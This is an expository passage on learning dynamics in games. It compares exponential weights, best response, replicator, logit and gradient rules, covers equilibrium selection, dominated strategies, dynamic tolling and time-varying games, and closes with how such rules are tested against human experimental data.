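x_{k+1} = Q(ηS_k) = Q(ηk F(x̄_k)).

The right-hand side is the logit response to average play with noise level 1/(ηk). Exponential weights is therefore fictitious play with noise that fades. With η = 0.5, the noise level is 0.2 after ten rounds and 0.002 after a thousand. Hadikhanloo and colleagues point out that a learning rate of 1/(εk) keeps the noise level fixed at ε. A rate proportional to 1/√k shrinks slowly enough that the noise still fades.

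Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009), in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*, work out what this implies in continuous time, where exponential weights becomes the replicator dynamic. Let X_t be the average of play up to time t. Starting from equal shares with a learning rate of 1, current play is x_t = Q(tF(X_t)), so an action that pays d less than the best one against X_t has a share of at most e^{−td}. Current play is thus close to a best response to X_t when t is large. Differentiating tX_t, which is the integral of past play, gives

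dX_t/dt = (x_t − X_t)/t.

If we measure time by s = log t, this becomes dX/ds = x − X. The average therefore follows the best-response dynamic with a vanishing error. Unequal starting shares only add (log x_{0,i})/t to each payoff, and this term also vanishes.

It follows that if every action is in use at the start and the average converges, its limit is a Nash equilibrium. In two-player zero-sum games, the link also gives a way to prove, without using regret, that the average approaches the set of equilibria. If the best-response dynamic cycles, the average may cycle too. In rock-paper-scissors with losses larger than gains, replicator play moves out to the boundary. Its average must approach either the equilibrium or a triangular cycle of the best-response dynamic. Hofbauer and colleagues cite Gaunersdorfer and Hofbauer, who argue separately that the triangle is the usual outcome.

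### Nonlinear payoffs

The derivation fails if payoffs are not linear, because the average payoff then differs from the payoff at the average state. Suppose that road A costs 3x² when a share x of drivers uses it, and road B always costs 4/3. The equilibrium share is still 2/3. Under exponential weights with η = 4, the share on A ends up alternating between about 0.075 and 0.940. Both roads then cost 4/3 on average, so neither gains an advantage in accumulated payoff. But the average share is only 0.51, at which road A would cost 0.77, so someone responding to average play would always choose A.

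Games with three or more players have the same problem, because a player's payoff depends on products of the others' probabilities. Suppose two opponents always show the same side of a coin, heads half the time and tails half the time. Two independent players with the same averages would show different sides half the time. Hofbauer and colleagues cite a three-player counterexample by Plank, in which the average over a closed replicator orbit is not a Nash equilibrium.

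### Five rules in matching pennies

Suppose both players start by showing heads with probability 0.8. Let u = 2p − 1 and v = 2q − 1, where p and q are the first and second players' probabilities of showing heads. Both u and v start at 0.6, and the equilibrium is at u = v = 0. The first player, who wins if the sides match, earns uv. The gap is |u| + |v|, which starts at 1.2. The five rules below are in continuous time, with a learning rate of 1 where a rule uses one.

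| Rule | Equations | Path | Gap at time 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | du/dt = sign(v) − u, dv/dt = −sign(u) − v | Spirals in | 0.008 |
| Equilibrium tracking | du/dt = −u, dv/dt = −v | Straight line to the centre | 0.008 |
| Logit, ε = 0.5 | du/dt = tanh(v/ε) − u, dv/dt = −tanh(u/ε) − v | Spirals in | Below 0.01 |
| Replicator | du/dt = (1 − u²)v, dv/dt = −(1 − v²)u | Closed loop | Between 0.77 and 1.2 |
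| Projected gradient | du/dt = 2v, dv/dt = −2u | Circle | Between 0.85 and 1.2 |

Best response and equilibrium tracking have the same gap at every moment, 1.2e^{−t}, although they follow very different paths. Players who best respond always move toward a pure strategy, however close they are to the equilibrium, so their circuits around it become shorter and quicker. By time 5 they have completed about 31 circuits. Measured by this gap, players who know the equilibrium converge no faster here than players who know only which action currently has the highest payoff.

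The logit update reaches the exact equilibrium because both sides have the same equilibrium probability. Once play is near the centre, its distance from equilibrium shrinks as e^{−t}. The noise level ε doesn't change this rate and affects only how fast play circles the equilibrium.

Under the replicator dynamic, each player's probability of heads swings between 0.884 and 0.116, and one circuit takes about 7.8 units of time. The log-odds of p change at the rate 4q − 2 and stay between −2.03 and 2.03. The average of q up to time t is therefore within 1/t of 1/2. Since 1/t is e^{−s} when s = log t, the average approaches 1/2 at the rate expected from the link with best response.

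### What happens to a dominated action

An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do. Not every learning rule eliminates such actions. In the table, the dominated action's payoff is always at least c lower than another action's. The last column is for two actions whose payoffs always differ by 0.5, with equal starting shares, γ = 0.1, ε = 0.5 and η = 0.5.

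| Rule | Dominated action in general | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | Share shrinks by the factor 1 − γ each round | Below 1% after 38 rounds |
| Equilibrium tracking | The same | Below 1% after 38 rounds |
| Logit | Survives, with a long-run share of at most 1/(1 + e^{c/ε}) | Stays near 27% |
| Exponential weights | Its ratio to the better action shrinks by at least e^{−ηc} each round | Below 1% after 19 rounds |
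| Projection of accumulated payoffs | Disappears for good in finite time | Gone after 4 rounds |
| Projected gradient | Can survive in some games | Gone after 4 rounds |

*Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, 2014) proves the results for accumulated payoffs in continuous time and also covers actions that become dominated only after others have disappeared.

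The last two rules in the table differ in whether they always retain past payoff differences. Suppose we add to rock-paper-scissors a weak version of scissors that always earns slightly less than the ordinary one. Under the rule that accumulates payoffs, the weak version's disadvantage keeps growing. Under projected gradient, both kinds of scissors can fall to zero while rock is popular, which erases the difference between them, and both can return when scissors becomes attractive again.

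Imitation rules usually eliminate dominated actions, but rules that let players take up unused actions often don't, with best response the main exception. *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022) explains that rules of the second kind let dominated actions survive because they give rare actions an advantage. It also finds that some reasonable imitation rules favour rare or common actions and let dominated ones survive, so a modeller can't assume that imitation will eliminate them.

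### Several equilibria and two actions

A large population with two actions is the simplest case with several equilibria. If the actions have shares x_1 and x_2 and payoffs F_1 and F_2, the replicator dynamic is dx_1/dt = x_1x_2(F_1 − F_2), and the best-response dynamic moves everyone toward the action with the higher payoff. Both raise the share of the better action, so they lead to the same equilibrium from any starting point with both actions in use, and differ only in speed. Golman and Page (2009) start from this known result in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*. A rule's basin of attraction for an equilibrium is the set of states from which play reaches it.

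The logit update is a partial exception. Suppose people from one population meet in pairs and earn 1 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Under best response and the replicator dynamic, the population moves to B if more than a third of people start by choosing B. Under the logit update with a noise level of 0.2, a starting share of about 27% is enough for most people to end up choosing B. Under equilibrium tracking, the outcome depends on the modeller's selection rule.

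Two individual players can also reach different equilibria under different rules, because they may start with different probabilities. In the same coordination game, suppose the first player chooses B with probability 0.5 and the second with probability 0.1. B is a player's best response when the other's probability of B is above 1/3, so the first player moves toward A and the second toward B. Under continuous best response, the second player's probability of B passes 1/3 while the first's is still 0.37, so both end at B. Under the replicator dynamic, the second player moves more slowly, because an action's probability grows slowly when it is low. The first player's probability of B falls below 1/3 before the second's can rise above it, so both end at A.

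### A three-action game in which the rules almost never agree

With three actions, the rules can reach different outcomes from nearly all starting points, even in a single population. Golman and Page construct a family of games with a parameter N. For N = 5, each player receives the following payoffs when two players meet.

| | Other plays 1 | Other plays 2 | Other plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 1 | −5 | −0.2 |
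| **Action 2** | −123 | 2 | 2 |
| **Action 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The population is at a strict equilibrium when everyone uses action 1, and also when everyone uses action 2. Suppose a third of the population starts on each action.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff at the start | −1.4 | −39.7 | 0 |
| Rate of change under best response | −0.33 | −0.33 | +0.67 |
| Rate of change under the replicator dynamic | +4.1 | −8.7 | +4.6 |

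Under best response, people first move to action 3, and the shares of actions 1 and 2 shrink in the same proportion. Action 1 stays unattractive because its payoff is −5 against a user of action 2 and only 1 against a user of action 1, and there are always as many users of action 2 as of action 1. Action 2 has a payoff of 2 − 125x_1, so it becomes the best response once the share on action 1 falls to 0.016. Everyone then moves to action 2.

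The replicator dynamic compares each action's payoff with the average, which is −13.7 at the start. Action 1's payoff is much higher, so its share grows even though it isn't the best response. Action 2 disappears quickly, and action 1's payoff is then x_1 − 0.2x_3, which is higher than action 3's. Everyone ends up playing action 1.

For any N above 2, action 1 pays 1, −N and −1/N against actions 1, 2 and 3, and action 2 pays 2 − N³ against action 1. If actions 1 and 2 both start with shares above 1/N, best response leads to action 2 and the replicator dynamic leads to action 1. This covers (1 − 2/N)² of all starting points, which is 36% for N = 5 and 96% for N = 100.

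This is consistent with the link to average play, which limits the possible outcomes but does not determine which one play reaches. The replicator dynamic resembles a best response only once the noise level 1/t is small, and by then play may already be heading for a different equilibrium.

Golman and Page admit that games in this family are unlikely to arise in practice, so they offer a more natural example based on the stag hunt. Hunting hare always pays 2, and hunting stag pays N + 1 if the other player also hunts stag and 1 otherwise. A third action, predation, takes N² from anyone playing a fourth, naive action and earns nothing against the others. The naive action never pays more than zero, so hare strictly dominates it. With N = 100 and equal starting shares, predation is the best response at first. As players switch to it, the shares of stag hunters and naive players shrink until hare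 pays more than either stag or predation. Best-response play therefore ends with everyone hunting hare and earning 2.

The replicator dynamic leads to the stag equilibrium, where everyone earns 101. Predators gain what the naive lose, so predation doesn't affect the average payoff, and stag hunters continue to earn more than the average. A dominated action can thus change the outcome before it disappears. *Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt* finds more generally that cultural learning reaches the cooperative equilibrium more often than belief-based learning in a class of such games.

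Disagreement on this scale requires special payoffs. In a three-action coordination game that Haruvy and Stahl used in experiments, Golman and Page find that the two rules disagree only on a small set of starting points. They also prove that an equilibrium's basins under the two rules can have almost no overlap only if the equilibrium action is a best response at almost no starting points. This result applies to equilibria whose action beats the average payoff throughout a neighbourhood that does not shrink as the payoffs become more extreme. The original article wrongly stated it for all strict equilibria, and Golman and Page corrected it in an erratum.

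*Learning by replicator and best-response* (Castro, 2016) gives a condition under which the two rules agree. Suppose a game has an unstable equilibrium in which every action is in use and a stable equilibrium in which everyone uses the same action. The stable equilibrium lies in a region bounded by lines on which two actions have equal payoffs. If replicator play can't leave this region, both rules lead from anywhere inside it to the stable equilibrium. The three-action game above doesn't meet the condition because none of its equilibria uses all three actions.

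### Populations that mix the rules

*Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* (Golman, 2010) shows that a population that mixes two rules can reach an equilibrium that neither rule would reach alone. When people in the model revise their strategies, they copy others in one of two ways. With probability p, they follow the imitation rule that produces the replicator dynamic. Otherwise, they copy only those who use the current best response, which produces the same paths as best-response updating but at a different speed.

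The game has five actions and a payoff parameter N. It has three strict equilibria, in which everyone uses action 2, everyone uses action 3, or everyone uses action 4. Action 5 does very badly, and action 1 does well only against action 5, so action 1 is attractive only at first. As N grows, almost all starting points lead to action 2 under imitation of the best and to action 3 under the replicator dynamic. Under any mixture of the two rules, almost all starting points lead to action 4, which has the lowest payoff of the three equilibria.

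While people are moving to action 1, actions 3 and 4 fare differently under the two rules. Under imitation of the best, actions 3 and 4 shrink as fast as action 5, which has a very low payoff, so they no longer keep action 2 unattractive. Under the replicator dynamic, actions 3 and 4 grow because action 5 makes the average payoff so low, and action 3 eventually benefits more from its own growth. In the mixed population, actions 3 and 4 shrink slowly enough to keep action 2 unattractive, and action 4 becomes the next best response.

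The result holds for any p strictly between 0 and 1, but the payoffs may have to be enormous. The proof requires action 4 to start with a share above ln(N)/N^p. If a fifth of the population starts on each action, N must exceed about 1,300 for p = 0.5 and 10²⁴ for p = 0.1. This condition is sufficient, so smaller values of N might also work. Still, the theorem gives little reason to worry about a few people with a different rule in an ordinary game.

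### Cycles that are stable under both rules

The two rules agree much more closely about cycles in games with finitely many players. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) give a test for whether a repeating sequence of pure action profiles attracts play from an open set of starting points. They prove that such a sequence is stable under the best-response dynamic exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic.

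The test follows each action's score:

1. While players are at one profile of the cycle, each score grows at a constant rate, which is the action's payoff against that profile.
2. The next switch occurs when the new action's score catches up with the old one's. The waiting time is the difference between the two scores divided by the new action's payoff advantage.
3. The scores at the switch are therefore a fixed matrix times the scores at the previous switch.
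4. Multiplying these matrices around the cycle gives a single matrix for a full lap.
5. The cycle is stable if this matrix has a single largest eigenvalue λ, in absolute value, and scores that start at its eigenvector follow the cycle, with a positive waiting time at every profile.

When the test succeeds, λ is real and greater than 1, and each lap eventually lasts about λ times as long as the one before. In Shapley's three-action game, λ is about 9.9, which matches the growth of the runs in fictitious play.

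The same test works for the replicator dynamic because the scores keep growing. Once the differences between them are large, the softmax puts almost all the probability on the leading action, except briefly around each switch. As the scores grow, the difference between replicator and best-response play over a lap shrinks to zero. Replicator play therefore stays longer and longer near each pure profile before moving to the next.

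In matching pennies, by contrast, one lap of the cycle returns the relative scores to their starting values, so the largest eigenvalue is 1. Play can follow the cycle forever but is not drawn toward any particular orbit. Biggar and Papadimitriou show that the same holds for every cycle of four profiles.

For some cycles, we can establish stability without computing the matrices. A cycle is stable under both rules if it has more than four profiles and every switch off the cycle lowers the payoff of the player who makes it. Shapley's game and Jordan's three-player game both have such a cycle. The condition depends only on how players rank the outcomes, so we can check it without measuring payoffs exactly.

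The test takes polynomial time in the size of the game and the length of the cycle, but it needs a candidate cycle as input. It is still an open question whether an efficient algorithm can find a stable cycle or determine that a game has none.

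## Running the rules while payoffs or tolls change

Basins of attraction and stable cycles describe play in a game whose payoffs stay fixed. A city that revises a toll while drivers are still adjusting changes the game they are learning, and their choices then influence the next toll. Weather, fuel prices and new participants also change payoffs, at speeds nobody controls. When payoffs change, a rule that converges in a fixed game may follow the moving equilibrium closely or lag behind it, and some rules that circle the equilibrium in a fixed game can swing further and further away from it.

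### A fast update and a slow one

Maheshwari and colleagues pair the players' update with a similar one for a designer, such as a city that sets tolls:

x_{k+1} = (1 − γ_k) x_k + γ_k f(x_k, p_k),

p_{k+1} = (1 − β_k) p_k + β_k e(x_k).

Here p_k lists the payments in round k, f(x_k, p_k) is the players' target given those payments, and e(x_k) is the designer's target. Both step sizes must have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares, and the ratio β_k/γ_k must go to zero. With γ_k = k^{−a} and β_k = k^{−b}, these conditions require 0.5 < a < b ≤ 1. The lower bound keeps the sums of squares finite, the upper bound keeps the sums of the steps infinite, and a < b makes the ratio go to zero.

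The two speeds can take a long time to separate. With a = 0.6 and b = 1, the ratio is 0.16 after 100 rounds, 0.06 after 1,000, and 0.01 after 100,000.

The designer's target is the externality, the cost that a player's choice imposes on everyone else. For a road, this is the ideal tax given earlier (traffic times the slope of the delay), and the city can calculate it from current traffic without knowing how drivers learn. If the payments stop changing, each player's own marginal cost plus the payment equals the marginal cost to society, so the conditions for a Nash equilibrium are the same as those for the lowest social cost.

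Many earlier methods instead change the toll in whichever direction lowers social cost at equilibrium. Maheshwari and colleagues show how this can fail with two roads, where the travel time on each equals its share of the traffic. Once the tolls differ by more than 1, everyone uses the road with the lower toll, and a small change in either toll doesn't make anyone switch. The method stops there, with an average travel time of 1 instead of the 1/2 that an even split would give. Externality payments don't get stuck, because the toll on the crowded road moves toward 1 and the toll on the empty road moves toward 0 until some drivers switch.

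### The two stages of the proof

The proof that play and payments converge treats the two speeds separately.

1. Relative to the players' steps, the payments move at a speed proportional to β_k/γ_k, which goes to zero. Players therefore face an almost constant game, and play approaches x*(p_k), the equilibrium under the current payments.
2. On the designer's slower timescale, players are always almost at equilibrium. The payments therefore follow dp/dt = e(x*(p)) − p, apart from an error that vanishes. If this equation leads to the optimal payments, and play and payments stay bounded, the discrete process converges to the optimum.

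The first stage relies on the assumption that, for every fixed payment, continuous-time play reaches the Nash equilibrium from any starting point. In the 2022 version, Maheshwari and colleagues state that this convergence is not their focus. The theorem therefore shows that play still converges when the toll changes slowly, but it does not prove that play converges when the toll is fixed.

The second stage also needs checking for each class of games. For general road networks, Maheshwari and colleagues prove only local convergence. Their result requires that traffic and tolls start close enough to the optimum, that the steps are small enough, and that every cheapest route carries some traffic at the optimum.

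### One toll rule and different drivers

On the two roads used in earlier examples, total travel time is lowest at an even split. Noise also pulls logit players toward an even split, so that example would hide the difference between rules. Suppose instead that road B costs 2.6 − x, where x is still the share of drivers on road A, which costs 2x. Without a toll, the equilibrium share is x = 0.867. Total travel time is

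2x² + (1 − x)(2.6 − x) = 3(x − 0.6)² + 1.52,

which is lowest at x = 0.6.

An extra driver adds 2x to the other drivers' total travel time on road A and 1 − x on road B. Only the difference between the tolls affects the choice of road, so the city can charge 3x − 1 on road A and nothing on road B. With a toll of τ, the equilibrium share on A is (2.6 − τ)/3. Substituting this into 3x − 1 gives a target toll of 1.6 − τ, so the second stage of the proof becomes

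dτ/dt = 1.6 − 2τ.

The toll converges to 0.8 and the share on A to 0.6, as intended.

Logit players stop instead where their choices match the softmax of current payoffs. With the toll at 3x − 1, the advantage of road A is 3.6 − 6x, and the condition is

ε log(x/(1 − x)) = 3.6 − 6x.

For ε = 0.5, the solution is x = 0.575, with a toll of 0.725.

| Players | Toll rule | Share on A | Toll | Total travel time |
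|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach Nash equilibrium | None | 0.867 | 0 | 1.733 |
| Reach Nash equilibrium | Externality | 0.600 | 0.800 | 1.520 |
| Logit, ε = 0.5 | None | 0.714 | 0 | 1.559 |
| Logit, ε = 0.5 | Externality | 0.575 | 0.725 | 1.522 |
| Exponential weights, all start on B | Externality | 0 | −1 | 2.600 |

Total travel time changes little near its minimum, so the first two kinds of driver do almost equally well with the toll in place. But the toll's estimated saving is 0.213 if drivers reach Nash equilibrium and only 0.037 if they follow the logit update, because noise already keeps many logit drivers off road A. A city that assumed the wrong rule could overstate the benefit almost sixfold.

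In the last row, exponential weights is stuck at one of its extra fixed points, even though the city pays drivers 1 to use the empty road.

Whether 0.575 is worse than 0.6 depends on what the noise represents. If drivers misjudge travel times, total travel time is the right measure, and 0.6 is better. If some drivers have a real preference for one road, a toll that moves them off it harms them in a way that travel time doesn't measure. The logit outcome minimises total travel time plus ε Σ x_i log x_i, an entropy term that accounts for such preferences.

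This distinction matters for *Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (2021), in which Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues study parallel roads where drivers arrive and leave at random and make noisy choices. They show that traffic and tolls end up near a fixed point that they describe as socially optimal. This point is also a stochastic user equilibrium, the transport researchers' term for an equilibrium of noisy choices. On the two roads here, a logit outcome under externality tolls fits both descriptions only if social cost includes the entropy term.

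A different toll rule can avoid the dependence on ε. In *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026), players update as before, but the designer adds β_k times the gradient of social cost to the current payment, as long as the result stays in a known safe set. In this example, the toll would change by β_k(6x − 3.6) per round, so it could stop changing only when x = 0.6. Logit drivers with ε = 0.5 would reach this share at a toll of about 0.6. The paper's guarantee assumes players converge to Nash equilibrium, so it doesn't cover logit drivers in general.

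A city that already knows the optimum can keep the toll constant. In a two-route example from *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (2026), a constant toll of 1/4 lowers expected travel time from 1/2 to the minimum, 7/16, if travellers are patient enough. If the city sets the wrong constant tolls, the loss is at most about twice the largest error in any route's toll.

### How slow the designer needs to be

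The slow designer makes the proof work, but convergence may not depend on it. Suppose that drivers follow the equilibrium-tracking update on these two roads, and that both step sizes are constant. Let d be the distance of the share on A from 0.6, and s the distance of the toll from 0.8. Then

d′ = (1 − γ)d − (γ/3)s and s′ = (1 − β)s + 3βd,

where the prime marks the next round. Both distances shrink to zero for any γ and β between 0 and 1. With γ = β = 0.1, they eventually shrink by about 9% per round. A slower designer, with β = 0.01, reduces this to about 2%.

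However, if both sides take full steps (γ = β = 1) and traffic starts at the equilibrium without a toll, the share on A cycles through 0.867, 0.867, 0.333 and 0.333, while the toll cycles through 0, 1.6, 1.6 and 0. Each side responds to what the other did a round earlier. Total travel time is 1.733 in every round, so the toll does not reduce it.

### Following an equilibrium that keeps moving

Without a slow designer, the equilibrium may keep moving at a speed that players can't ignore. The lag bound δ/γ covers equilibrium tracking when each move is at most δ. Hadiji, Sachs and Guzmán (2026), in *Tracking Solutions of Time-Varying Variational Inequalities*, prove a similar result for many other rules. Variational inequalities are a class of problems that includes the first-order condition for a Nash equilibrium. The result requires only that each update multiply the distance to the current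 equilibrium by at most a constant C below 1. If d_t is this distance in round t and s_t is how far the equilibrium has moved since the previous round, then over T rounds

Σ d_t² ≤ (1/(1 − C)²) Σ s_t² + d_1²/(1 − C).

To prove this, they show that d_{t+1}² is at most C d_t² + s_{t+1}²/(1 − C), and add up over all rounds.

Equilibrium tracking has C = 1 − γ. Two Cournot firms that make full best-response jumps have C = 1/2, so in the long run their average squared distance from equilibrium is at most four times the average squared movement. Projected gradient satisfies the condition in strongly monotone games if the step is small enough. Exponential weights doesn't satisfy it in matching pennies, because play moves away from the equilibrium even when the game is fixed.

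Movement here means the sum of the equilibrium's squared moves. If this sum grows more slowly than T, the average squared distance goes to zero. For example, moves of size 1/√t have squares that add up to only about log T, so players eventually follow the equilibrium closely even though it never settles. If the equilibrium moves by the same amount every round, the bound allows a permanent lag. Hadiji and colleagues show that the factor 1/(1 − C)² cannot be improved for all such rules.

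Noise makes tracking much harder. Suppose the sum of squared moves grows like √T. With exact payoffs, the average squared distance then falls at least as fast as T^{−1/2}. For strongly monotone games with noisy payoffs, Hadiji and colleagues cite a bound by Duvocelle and co-authors that falls only like T^{−1/6}.

Players who see only their own costs have even less to go on. Dong, Wang and Yu (2024), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*, consider a rule for such players in monotone games and measure change in two ways:

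- If the game settles down, they add up how far each round's cost gradients are from those of the final game. When this total grows like T^α, their bound on the distance between current play and the final equilibrium is of order T^{α − 1/4}, up to logarithmic factors. The bound shrinks only if α is below 1/4.
- If the game keeps changing, they add up the distances that the equilibrium moves. When this total grows like T^φ, their bound on the average of F(x)·(x* − x) is of order T^{−2(1−φ)/3}, again up to logarithmic factors. This quantity is never larger than the gap, so a small value doesn't guarantee that players have little to gain by deviating.

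*Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) covers players with a common interest whose actions also affect a shared state that carries over between rounds. The players' average squared equilibrium gap goes to zero if the total change in costs and outside disturbances grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

Averages over a whole run can hide recent failures. After 10,000 rounds, the last 100 carry only 1% of the weight. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games*, therefore give past gaps exponentially shrinking weights. With a factor of 0.9 per round, for example, a gap from 20 rounds ago counts for about 12% of its original weight. They bound this measure in terms of how much the equilibrium and the payoffs change, plus any error in estimating gradients, and give conditions under which it goes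 to zero.

### When players should aim at the average game

Players sometimes do better not to follow every change. Al Taha, Rokade and Parise (2024), in *Learning in Time-Varying Monotone Network Games with Dynamic Populations*, study games in which each player takes part in a round with a fixed probability and the links between players are drawn anew each round. Players who are present take a projected gradient step, and the others keep their strategy. The equilibrium can jump each round, so its total movement may grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

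If the game in which players minimise their expected cost is strongly monotone and the steps shrink in the usual way, play still converges to its equilibrium with probability one. With suitable steps proportional to 1/k, the expected distance from this equilibrium falls like 1/√k.

In a large population, this strategy is also nearly optimal in most individual rounds, because each player responds to an average over many others and random absences largely cancel out. The most a player could gain by deviating shrinks roughly like √(log N / N), where N is the number of players. Going from 100 to 10,000 players cuts this bound to about a seventh. The result is less useful for small groups, where one absence can change the best response considerably.

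Shrinking steps work well for random changes around a stable average, but poorly if the average itself moves. Suppose players track the equilibrium with a step of 1/k in round k, and the equilibrium shifts permanently after round 1,000. By round 2,000 they have covered only half of the shift. A constant step of 0.1 would cover more than 99% of it in 44 rounds, but the players would keep responding to noise forever.

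### Games that change in a cycle

Daily and seasonal patterns make payoffs repeat. Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe (2025) show in *Synchronization in Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games Triggers Divergence from Nash Equilibrium* that the timing of these patterns can matter more than their size.

In their example, two players play matching pennies, but the first player's payoff is 1 + 0.1 cos ωt when both show heads and 1 − 0.1 cos ωt when both show tails, where the frequency ω sets how fast the payoffs change. The equilibrium probabilities of heads stay between 0.475 and 0.525. The players follow a gradient rule in continuous time. If payoffs were fixed, this rule would make them circle the equilibrium at angular speed α = 2, or once every 3.14 units of time.

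If the payoffs change at a different speed, play follows a complicated but bounded path and its time average converges. If ω is also 2, each cycle of the payoffs pushes play further from the average equilibrium, and the distance grows by about 0.035 per unit of time. Players who start at 1/2 would reach the limits of 0 and 1 after about 14 units, or four and a half circuits.

In this example, players circle at a constant speed. For general two-action zero-sum games with smooth periodic payoffs, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the time average typically diverges when α/ω is a whole number, where α is now the average circling speed. Otherwise it converges, though not necessarily to the equilibrium of the average game.

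The proofs omit the constraint that probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. In simulations that include it, play still swings widely when the speeds match, but the time averages converge. Real probabilities cannot grow without bound, so the practical risk is large, persistent swings. Simulations without the constraint show the same resonance in games with three and six actions.

This kind of resonance requires a rule that makes play circle without pulling it inward. Under equilibrium tracking in continuous time, the same payoff changes with ω = 2 would move each player's probability by only about 0.011 in either direction. The logit update also pulls play inward in matching pennies, so the effects of small periodic changes cannot build up without limit.

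When a strongly monotone game changes in a repeating pattern, players can keep a separate strategy for each phase, so that the equilibrium for each strategy stays fixed. Hadiji and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm that tries several possible periods and combines the results with exponential weights. For a period of k rounds, the total squared error grows like k log T, whereas the general tracking bound allows growth proportional to T.

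Ignoring the pattern can be risky even if the solution never moves. Hadiji and colleagues find that when gradient descent with a constant step faces a repeating sequence of functions with the same minimum, it can converge, cycle or become chaotic, depending on the step size.

### Checks for a simulation

A toll that has stopped changing doesn't show that players have reached equilibrium. Several inexpensive checks can reveal a problem.

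**It helps to vary the ratio of speeds.** If dividing β by ten and running the simulation for ten times as many rounds changes the final state, the first result may reflect the lag between players and designer. Much larger values of β are also worth trying, since the four-round cycle above appears only when both sides take full steps. If payoffs are periodic, the periods tested should include the time play takes to complete a circuit when payoffs are fixed, which has to be measured first.

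It helps to plot the gap in every round, with the current toll included, and to look at recent values as well as the overall average. In the two-road example, logit players with ε = 0.5 settle at a gap of 0.064, because the 42.5% of drivers on road B could each save 0.15 by switching. Under exponential weights, the drivers stuck on road B have a gap of 3.6, even though traffic and the toll have stopped changing.

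Every rule should be run from the same set of starting states, including some close to the boundary. Hankins and colleagues simulate a road network with three routes in which a toll on one route raises the average payoff at equilibrium from −8.5 to −8. They run three learning rules, each from a different starting state, and play converges in each case. This is a useful demonstration, but running all nine combinations of rule and starting state would separate the effect of the rule from that of the starting state.

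## Which rule fits the behaviour of people

In experiments, people most often respond partially and noisily to recent payoffs. They rarely jump all the way to a best response or move straight towards equilibrium. This behaviour fits best-response updating with small steps or the logit update better than equilibrium tracking. The evidence is weaker on whether people respond to current payoffs or accumulate past ones, as in exponential weights.

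### How to test a rule

A test has four steps.

1. Write the rule's prediction for the next round as a function of what players have seen so far.
2. Estimate its parameters from part of the data, such as the early rounds or half of the groups.
3. Keep those estimates fixed and predict the rest.
4. Compare the errors with those of simple benchmarks.

When strategies are numbers, such as a firm's output q, we can estimate the step size γ as the slope from regressing the change in output on the distance to the best response. When players choose among a few actions, the usual method is to pick the parameters that maximize the average log-probability of the choices they made. With three actions, a rule that gives each action equal probability scores −1.10 per choice, and a rule that always gives the actual choice a probability of one half scores −0.69.

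A learning rule can beat random guessing just by favouring popular actions. More demanding benchmarks include repeating the last action, each player's past action frequencies, Nash equilibrium and logit equilibrium. Predicting play in a new game is also harder than predicting later rounds of the same one.

Boylan and El-Gamal (1990), in *Fictitious Play*, start with a prior probability that people follow fictitious play and another that they best respond to the last round, then update both with data from several experiments.

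A useful test is a game in which the rules predict different behaviour. Suppose road A is faster than road B by 0.5 for ten days, and from then on both take the same time whatever the traffic. Logit players drift back to an even split, because their target depends only on current payoffs. Exponential weights with η = 1 leaves more than 99% of drivers on road A, because A keeps its accumulated lead. Data from the first ten days would separate the rules less clearly, because both move drivers toward road A while it is faster.

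### How far back players look

Best response to the last round and fictitious play differ only in memory. We can connect them with a discount factor φ between 0 and 1. If a_k is what the others did in round k, a player's belief z about the others moves according to

z_{k+1} = φz_k + (1 − φ)a_k.

When φ = 0, only the last round counts. As φ approaches 1, all past rounds count almost equally, as in fictitious play. The belief follows the form shared by the three updates, with step size 1 − φ and the latest play as its target.

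In *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games*, Cheung and Friedman (1997) fitted a belief-learning model to individual players across various payoff tables and information conditions. Fictitious play described some players well, best response to the last round described others, and some were in between. Versions that gave all players the same parameters fitted significantly worse and sometimes led to wrong conclusions. For example, if half the players remember every round and half remember only the last, a pooled estimate could suggest a medium-length memory that no player has.

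These results favour best responses to some record of play, but they don't support a single length of memory.

### A model that contains several rules

Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, test belief-based learning against reinforcement, in which players repeat actions that have paid them well. Their model gives each action j a score A_j, called its attraction. In round k,

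N_k = ρN_{k−1} + 1,

A_{j,k} = [φN_{k−1}A_{j,k−1} + w_j π_{j,k}] / N_k.

Here π_{j,k} is the payoff that action j gave, or would have given, against the others' actions in that round. The weight w_j is 1 for the action the player chose and δ for all others. N measures the player's experience, φ controls how fast old attractions fade, and ρ controls how fast old experience fades. In the logit version, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(λA_j).

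Setting the parameters to particular values gives several familiar rules, if N starts at 1.

| Rule | δ | φ | ρ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the last round | 1 | 0 | 0 | very large |
| Logit response to the last round | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/ε |
| Fictitious play | 1 | 1 | 1 | very large |
| Exponential weights | 1 | 1 | 0 | η |
| Reinforcement by own payoffs only | 0 | any | any | any |

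Attractions are sums of payoffs when ρ = 0 and averages of payoffs when ρ = φ. Pangallo, Sanders and Galla (2022) note in *Towards a taxonomy* that the model also contains a finite-memory version of the replicator dynamic. Equilibrium tracking is not a special case of the model, because its players use only payoffs from their own actions and never compute an equilibrium.

Camerer and Ho calibrated the model on part of three experimental data sets and predicted the rest. Their estimates of δ were generally around 0.5, so payoffs from actions players did not choose counted about half as much as payoffs they received. This is evidence against both pure reinforcement (δ = 0) and standard exponential weights (δ = 1). Estimates of φ were mostly between 0.8 and 1. If φ = 0.8 and ρ = 0, a payoff loses about 90% of its influence on the score within ten rounds.

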